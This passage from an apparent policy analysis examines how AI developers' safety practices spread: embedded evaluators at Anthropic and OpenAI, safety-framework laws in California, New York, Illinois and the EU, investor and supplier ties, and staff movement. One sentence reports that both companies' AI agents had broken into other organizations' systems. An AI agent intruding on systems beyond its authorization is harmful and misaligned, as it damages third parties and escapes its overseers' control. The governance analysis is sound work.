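Besides the payment, Accenture had another conflict of interest, because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership the two companies had announced in December 2025. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluations addressed this. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may matter little to it, but a harsh report could still damage a partnership that helps it sell AI to its other clients.

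Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that the free computing power and access to unreleased models it receives give it reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators also have little bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. At least 20 are often necessary, according to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted.

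In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in late September, Apollo Research warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. By then the negotiations had become difficult. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had begun to change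 by October 8.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It also set out expectations for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic was developing three tiers of access. METR was in the highest tier and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, were at an early stage and had more limited rights. METR, which had fewer commercial ties than Accenture, had therefore received the fullest access, although Anthropic had announced Accenture first.

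OpenAI took longer. In October, shortly after dismissing three employees who worked on safety, it wrote in a post that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, CNBC reported. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

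METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the easiest to compare. The details of METR's access come from Reuters and from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The details of Apollo's access come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

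| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve the company before substantive talks with anyone else |
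| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

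The other three agreements are narrower than Altman's phrase suggests. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

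Altman's promise is strong evidence of copying. He endorsed a named rival's proposal within a day and repeated its most distinctive condition. No developer had yet tried employee-like access, so he had no results to go by and no majority to follow. The remaining explanations are the standing of the company that went first and a wish not to look less careful than it did. Shared pressure also contributed. Both companies' AI agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems, and in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* Altman says that slowing down had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. That pressure better explains why both companies wanted a remedy than why they announced the same one on the same day.

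Copying less clearly explains what OpenAI did in November. By then it had also signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Its announcement cited the accord but, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may have been carrying out the promise it had copied from Anthropic, or the looser one it had made at the White House.

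By December, Mowshowitz judged that neither company had delivered everything that "employee-like access" implied. Anthropic had come closer, at least with METR. He thought even well-meaning companies found it hard to open themselves up while protecting their intellectual property. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had both supported Amodei's essay in September, but Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman was the only one of Amodei's rivals who also promised to let evaluators in.

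## What regulators demand

Governments exert coercive pressure when they impose the same requirement on every developer and penalize those that don't comply. For example, a legislature or agency might require every large developer to publish a safety framework. Someone then has to decide what counts as compliance.

A law that requires a developer to assess and reduce catastrophic risk does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk may remain, so its meaning is more open to dispute than that of an exact rule such as a speed limit. The developer answers these questions before any official does, because its staff must write the safety framework before anyone can inspect it.

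### How companies shape the meaning of a law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this process in American employment law and summarized her work in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but gave them little guidance on how to show they were complying. Large employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits before there was much sign that courts agreed. Once most large employers had these measures, judges increasingly treated them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that a law's content comes partly from the organizations that have to obey it.

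Grievance procedures are a clear example. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the chance to complain. Personnel managers had promoted such procedures as legal protection for years before the Court gave them that effect. Edelman and four colleagues studied a sample of federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and reported in 2011 that judges had increasingly deferred to structures of this kind.

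Judges may have had good reasons, since a grievance procedure does help some employees and a court can't easily see how well one works in practice. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Edelman had decades of rulings to study and the first American law on safety frameworks took effect only in January 2026. If her account applies to AI, we should expect loosely worded laws, filled in with what companies already do, and officials who come to accept the companies' version. The texts of the laws already provide evidence about the wording and where it came from, but it may take years to learn how officials will respond.

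### The laws on safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Office can add models trained with fewer. The companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out that the Act words these duties broadly. The details are in a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025.

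Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act lets signatories use it to show that they comply, while companies that refuse must find another way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, though it still has to obey the Act.

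Companies and experts fought hardest over outside testing. CSIS reports that industry thought requiring it also went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified people.

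California passed the first American law aimed at frontier models, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Most of the law's duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

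The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from using its own models internally. That wording requires little. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to use any. The developer must also review the framework every year, publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

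Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside evaluation and stopped developers from releasing high-risk models, according to CSIS. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how the changes replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now lead to a fine of up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and the limit for later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million.

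Some differences from California's law remain. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office in New York can write further rules.

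Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeats California's ten topics almost word for word but adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count. The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have little experience of applying these to the safety of frontier models. Developers and the firms they hire will probably settle such points first, much as personnel managers did after 1964.

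| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements | Starting date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | A safety framework; outside evaluation, with exceptions | On signing | None of its own |
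| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A published framework; reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but "in detail"; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for the framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million, in an earlier version of the bill |

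The state laws apply to few companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used, so the real number is probably higher. The EU's lower threshold covers at least fifteen more models.

California went on to regulate the auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, described the bill's scheme as voluntary. Unlike the Illinois act, SB 813 doesn't require developers to submit to an audit, but it may define what counts as a respectable auditor.

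### From company practice to law and back

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a legislative proposal published by Anthropic. In all nine, developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. The stricter bills failed, and the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside auditing to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

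Industry opposition is one explanation for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security". Yet he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and places most of its duties on companies with high revenue. His objection may have mattered in 2024, but the lighter burden on developers seems a better explanation of why the later bill passed.

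Legislators acknowledged that the statutes draw on company practice. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer defines its capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The quoted words allow a tiered system but don't require one. The leading developers already had such systems. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each step, and OpenAI's framework of December 2023 graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The drafters very likely had documents of this kind in mind, though the similarity can't show whether they took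 the idea from either company or from someone who had studied both.

Other parts of the statute match company practice less closely. Its ten topics cover several of the more common elements that METR found in the frameworks, including thresholds, safeguards, security, accountability and updates. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to state when it would stop developing a model or how its tests avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, which were the two rarest elements in METR's count. The statute does require developers to cover incidents and the internal use of models, which have no heading of their own in METR's list and which companies may not have covered unprompted.

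The five main American developers all had frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the statute can't be why they first adopted them, unless they were anticipating it. But it can make them keep frameworks they might otherwise drop, and it can make the frameworks more alike, since the companies' lawyers now work from the same ten topics. One of these topics is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". To address it, a company has to look at what its rivals do, so complying with the law involves some copying.

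State legislatures have copied one another too. Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described three states as using "the same core regulatory template". CSIS suspects a lock-in effect, in which once one state had enacted a version that industry could accept, other states found it easier to adopt that version than to reopen the argument.

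The companies were not the only influence on the rules. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups, and no AI developer, as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. CSIS says the laws and the companies' practices evolved together, because many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few developers also commented on nearly every proposal. On CSIS's account, shared experts explain some of the similarity that one might otherwise attribute to the companies' influence.

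Illinois offers the best evidence that industry alone doesn't shape these laws. Its compulsory audit goes beyond what California and New York had enacted, and legislators kept it. Yet the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have thought the audit was right, preferred a requirement that also binds their rivals, or expected to have a say in what the audit involves. We can't tell their motives from their support alone.

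### Fines for breaking one's own framework

A developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates SB 53, and the attorney general can seek a fine. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it may also discourage companies from promising anything definite.

A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer would advise the loosest wording that still covers the ten topics. Suppose one company promises in its framework to give outside evaluators at least 20 working days with every new model, and another says it will seek outside testing where appropriate. If both allow four days and then release their models, the first has broken its framework, but the second can probably argue that it did what it said. The Illinois audit may add to the incentive for loose wording. Auditors there must report material deviations from the act's requirements,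 which include following one's own framework, and they will find fewer deviations from a vague one.

A $1 million fine is hardly reason for a company to rewrite its policy and hedge its promises. Most of these duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and even at that threshold the fine is just 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under the EU's Act, the same company could face a fine of €15 million. But the $1 million fine may also be too small to make a company keep its promises. The bigger deterrent may be a public lawsuit by the attorney general.

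The law also limits how evasive a company can be. A framework must cover all ten topics, and a company that weakens a promise must publish the change and its reasons. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Apart from the law, recruits, customers and graders such as SaferAI may prefer a definite promise. A company that means to keep its word might welcome the risk of a fine, because that risk makes its promise easier to believe.

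These replies only partly solve the problem. Even if a company openly explains that it is replacing a fixed number of days with "adequate time", the new wording will be harder to enforce. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" is a more direct remedy, especially if the state's new office uses its power to write rules. The EU's Act partly avoids the problem because its duty to assess and reduce risk doesn't depend on what a company has promised.

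Researchers could test whether companies have become vaguer by applying SaferAI's criteria to each company's frameworks from before and after January 2026. A general drift toward looser wording would fit the legal incentive, but it wouldn't prove that the law caused the change, because competition and second thoughts about what is feasible can have the same effect. Companies that the law doesn't cover, such as Cohere if its models stay below the computing threshold, would make a useful comparison.

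### Pressure without legal force

The White House accord that OpenAI and other developers signed in September 2026 can't be enforced in court, and a company that ignores it faces no fine. The accord also lets the companies decide how much an outside evaluator can see and publish, which is where Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differed most.

Developers still have reason to comply with a White House request, because the federal government can hurt them in other ways. CSIS gives an example from June 2026, when the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. In the same month, the White House set up a voluntary program for testing models before release. By then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreements that allow a federal center to run such tests. Companies may well have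 agreed because they thought the tests useful, but a company that knows the government can cut off part of its market has a further reason to agree. DiMaggio and Powell had this kind of dependence in mind.

Congress could replace this mixture with a single law. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. CSIS found that the draft's section on frontier models uses the same main elements as the state laws, and that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. DiMaggio and Powell would expect one national authority to make developers more alike than several states do. But if Congress kept the elements the states have already enacted, it would mostly make permanent a version of good practice that the largest developers had accepted before any law required it.

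## Shared investors, suppliers and large customers

Developers also depend on the companies that invest in them, sell them chips and computing power, or buy their products in bulk. These companies can threaten to withhold something a developer needs, though they can't fine it. According to resource dependence theory, whoever controls what an organization needs can impose conditions on it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the theory its best-known form in 1978, and a textbook chapter, *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, summarizes it.

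A supplier's power depends on how much the resource matters and how easily the buyer could get it elsewhere. A cloud company that provides half of a developer's computing has a lot of power over it, unless the developer can move its work to another cloud within weeks. Dependence can also be mutual, as when the developer is the cloud company's largest customer. Organizations try to escape dependence by growing, finding other suppliers, giving a supplier's executive a seat on the board, or buying the supplier. Stronger organizations find this easier. In one study the chapter describes, powerful companies loosened their ties to their main investment bank and built relationships with others, while weaker companies had to stay with theirs.

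Shared suppliers and investors would make developers' safety practices more alike only if they used this power to ask for something about safety.

### Who owns and supplies whom

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, describes three early partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received equity, rights to some of the developers' revenue, and promises that the developers would spend much of the money on their services. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that the cloud companies had used such rights to varying degrees.

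At that time, different cloud companies backed OpenAI and Anthropic, but their backers soon overlapped. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it and Nvidia $30 billion.

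Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 added more ties. It raised $107.3 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. Part of this came from seven suppliers and partners that had agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private placement. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists their contributions, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the two largest outside stakes. The table shows the main overlaps, with more detail on Anthropic because it had to disclose its ties before it could sell shares.

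| Company | Stakes in frontier developers | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic; an investment in OpenAI | Cloud services and its own chips to Anthropic |
| Google | All of Google DeepMind; 13.7% of Anthropic | Cloud services and its own chips to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, including $1 billion in the placement | Cloud services to both |
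| Nvidia | Investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, including $10 billion in the placement | Chips to most developers |
| TSMC | Up to $500 million each in OpenAI and Anthropic, approved by its board | Manufacturing of most advanced chips |
| SpaceX | All of xAI | Computing capacity to Anthropic and Google |

SpaceX is an unlikely supplier to Anthropic because its owner, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's model Claude "evil". SpaceX's filings in May 2026 suggested that Anthropic might pay it about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Musk then said that SpaceX had agreed to only 180 days, after which either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). He wanted to be able to take the capacity back if his own company ran short. By November, Anthropic's filings put the possible total at $120.5 billion,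 according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX could damage a rival by cutting Anthropic off, but it would also damage itself. It earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

Anthropic has several suppliers, which weakens each one's influence over it. It told investors that it runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and can direct capacity wherever it is most needed, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). But its commitments to suppliers as a group are large. By early November it had committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras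 gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). The payments run over several years and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, but the total is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.96 billion. A company with commitments this large loses a lot by delaying a model, whether or not any supplier has asked it to hurry.

### When one investor owns two rivals

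Common ownership means the same investors hold shares in competing companies. The venture capital firm Sequoia, for example, had backed OpenAI and xAI before it invested in Anthropic. Broad index funds own Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and they will own Anthropic and SpaceX if the indexes add them.

In theory, investors who own shares in competing companies should care about costs that a single company ignores. Suppose an accident at company A would cost A 10 and its rival B 6, perhaps because customers would become wary of both companies' products or legislators would tighten the rules for everyone. A precaution that costs 12 would prevent the accident. A's managers won't spend 12 to save 10. But an investor who owns a tenth of each company would lose 1.6 from the accident (1.0 through A and 0.6 through B) and only 1.2 from the precaution, so she would want A to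 take it.

The investor's stakes in the two companies don't have to be equal. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of A and *b* of B gains from the precaution if 10*a* + 6*b* > 12*a*, that is, if *b* is more than a third of *a*. Google owns all of its own AI business and 13.7 percent of Anthropic. If the figures in the example applied to these two companies, an accident at Anthropic would cost Google 7.37, while Google's share of the cost of preventing it would be only 1.64. An accident at Google would cost Google 10.82, less than the 12 needed to prevent it. Google would therefore want Anthropic, where it has no vote, to take the precaution, but would not want to take it in its own business.

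The same investor might also prefer speed. An accident at A may send A's customers to B. If this reduces B's loss from 6 to less than 2, even an investor with equal stakes would rather not pay for the precaution. A shareholder that sells computing to A has another reason to prefer speed. If it owns a tenth of each company, it gains 0.4 from the precaution, but it loses overall if the resulting delay costs it 0.5 in computing profits. Investors in A and B may also want both to move fast if C, in which they own nothing, is about to overtake them.

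Common ownership doesn't solve the larger problem that a disaster would mostly hurt people who own neither company. If the accident also cost the public 100, the investor's calculation would stay the same unless courts or legislators made the companies pay.

Economists disagree about whether common owners affect how companies behave at all. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that shared shareholders had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later reexamined the evidence and found no such effect. Their dispute is about prices, so resolving it wouldn't show whether common owners would pay for safety.

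Minority shareholders may be unable to get what they want. The shares that Amazon, Google and the other partners hold in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs more money from them, but the share sale made Anthropic less dependent on any one of them.

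### Directors who sit on two boards

Companies can also learn practices from directors they share. *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (Davis and Greve, 1997) compares how two responses to hostile takeovers spread among large American companies. A poison pill lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a raider acquires a large stake, which makes the takeover more expensive. A golden parachute promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly between companies with directors in common, while parachutes spread more slowly, mainly among companies based in the same area. A director who has approved a pill at one company can explain it to another company's board and vouch for it.

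Shared directors may also help companies influence the law. Executives wanted their states to adopt laws against hostile takeovers, and the textbook chapter cites a 2005 study in which Vogus and Davis found that states adopted these laws sooner if their local companies shared many directors.

A safety framework could spread through shared directors, as the poison pill did, since both are written policies that a board can approve. But frontier developers have few directors in common. American law has banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914, and companies rarely invite suppliers or customers onto their boards because most don't want a director who will later negotiate prices with them. Davis found that by 1994 no more than 4 percent of large manufacturers had an executive from a major buyer or supplier as a director.

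Microsoft and OpenAI shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, six months before any developer published a safety framework, so he can't have passed one between the boards. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The observer could have seen how OpenAI's directors used their new framework before Microsoft wrote its own, but by then Microsoft had also promised in Seoul to publish one.

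Companies can share practical knowledge through a partnership even if they have no director in common. FTC staff found that some partners could place engineers in each other's companies. In a document quoted in the FTC's summary of its staff report, one cloud company wrote that a partnership would help it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models. The company could presumably also learn how its partner tests models.

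### Demands about safety

There is little public evidence that an investor, insurer or large customer has required a frontier developer to adopt a particular safety practice. Most of the contracts are confidential, and the FTC blacked out parts of its report, so outsiders may not know of such demands. The key terms that FTC staff summarized cover money, computing, information and exclusive rights. None is a safety requirement, though the staff were studying competition and had little reason to look for one.

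The closest thing to a safety condition comes from SpaceX, which reserved the right to take back its computing capacity if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity", according to NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026). As reported, the clause doesn't mention any test or safeguard that Anthropic must adopt. It also seems to let SpaceX, a competitor, judge what counts as harm.

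The order in which companies published their frameworks also gives little support to the idea that suppliers dictated developers' safety practices. Anthropic published before Google and Amazon, and OpenAI before Microsoft, so the developers that depended on outside computing published first. Nvidia, which supplies nearly everyone, also has a less complete framework than Anthropic or OpenAI. If the practice spread through these ties at all, it probably spread from the developers to their suppliers.

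Even a large customer has little leverage on its own to make demands of Anthropic. The company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse a group of banks or hospitals that all asked for the same outside test.

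Government customers can also press for fewer restrictions. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense insisted that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Insurers often make cover conditional on precautions, such as sprinklers in a warehouse. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure. An insurer that won't cover a catastrophe has little reason to require precautions against one, though it may still require them for the smaller risks it covers.

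Research on smaller companies gives some idea of how developers might respond if investors did apply pressure. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups. Many cared about scientific rigor, but their investors and clients often lacked the technical knowledge to appreciate it or cared more about business goals. The entrepreneurs responded by marketing their products with claims about AI that they privately disdained, while trying to keep their technical work sound.

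These startups needed investors far more than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and Winecoff and Watkins weren't studying catastrophic risks. But investors in a frontier developer may find it just as hard to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities is any good. If these investors asked for reassurance, every developer could easily give them a similar-sounding statement without changing how it tests its models.

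## Staff who move between developers and the profession they share

A developer's researchers can judge a test for dangerous abilities better than its investors can, and many of them learned to do this alongside people who now work for rivals. DiMaggio and Powell called the influence of such shared training and ties normative pressure. Selective hiring strengthens this pressure by keeping out many people who see things differently, and professional networks keep researchers in touch after they take jobs at different companies.

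Applicants do some of the selecting themselves. According to Harrison, Powell used to see colorfully dressed students dash into the bathroom before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

Staff who change jobs can take a practice with them. For example, a researcher who ran a certain test at one developer may set it up at another. A profession can also set standards for people who never change jobs, through papers, conferences and the opinions of colleagues elsewhere. These standards can reach every developer at once, whereas the spread of practices through job changes depends on who moves where.

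### Evidence from colleges, a bank and mutual funds

Programs that prepared students for a particular profession were controversial at American liberal arts colleges, which traditionally offered a general education. *Executive migration and institutional change* (Kraatz and Moore, 2002) found that in the 1970s and 1980s these colleges were more likely to adopt such programs if their president had recently come from a college that already had them. They were also more likely to do so if the president came from a lower-status college.

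The result for lower-status colleges suggests that presidents brought attitudes as well as skills, perhaps because they were less attached to an elite idea of what a college should teach. But trustees who already wanted the change may have picked an outsider to carry it out, in which case the president's arrival was partly a result of the decision to change.

Still and Strang (2009), in *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?*, studied which companies a bank's managers visited to learn from and which of those influenced the bank. The bank sent out 21 teams of managers to observe how other companies worked and recommend changes, as Strang describes in *Learning by Example*. The teams were more likely to visit prestigious companies and companies connected to the bank by executives who had moved between them, and these companies also had more influence afterwards. A reputation for excellence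 in the area under study made a visit more likely but didn't add influence, and financial performance affected neither.

Companies that shared a director with the bank had no special influence on it, whereas poison pills had spread quickly between companies that shared directors. This may be because boards approve takeover defenses such as poison pills, while managers choose whom to learn from about everyday operations and may trust a former colleague's account of how something works. Safety testing is more like everyday operations than like a takeover defense. However, this evidence comes from a single bank, and the influence of prestigious companies looks more like the copying that DiMaggio and Powell attributed to uncertainty.

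Professionals can also slow the spread of a practice. Jonsson (2009), in *Refraining from Imitation*, studied which new products Swedish mutual fund companies introduced. Financial analysts' norms conflicted with some of these products, including index funds, which follow the market, and funds that choose investments partly on ethical grounds. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that companies where analysts were a strong group adopted such products much more slowly than companies where analysts had less influence.

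Jonsson explained this by a "deviance discount", meaning that people systematically give less weight to the results of a controversial practice when they see others adopt it. A rival's successful index fund therefore impresses them less than an equally successful conventional fund. The analysts may also have been protecting their jobs, since an index fund needs few people to pick stocks. Professional norms and self-interest would both lead analysts to the same decision, so it is hard to say how much the norms contributed.

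*Normative barriers to imitation* (Jonsson and Regnér, 2009) divides imitation into identifying what to copy, being willing to copy it and being able to. Professional norms can make a company unwilling to copy a rival even when it easily could. A profession that is strong at some companies and weak at others may therefore make them less alike.

### Who moves, and what moves with them

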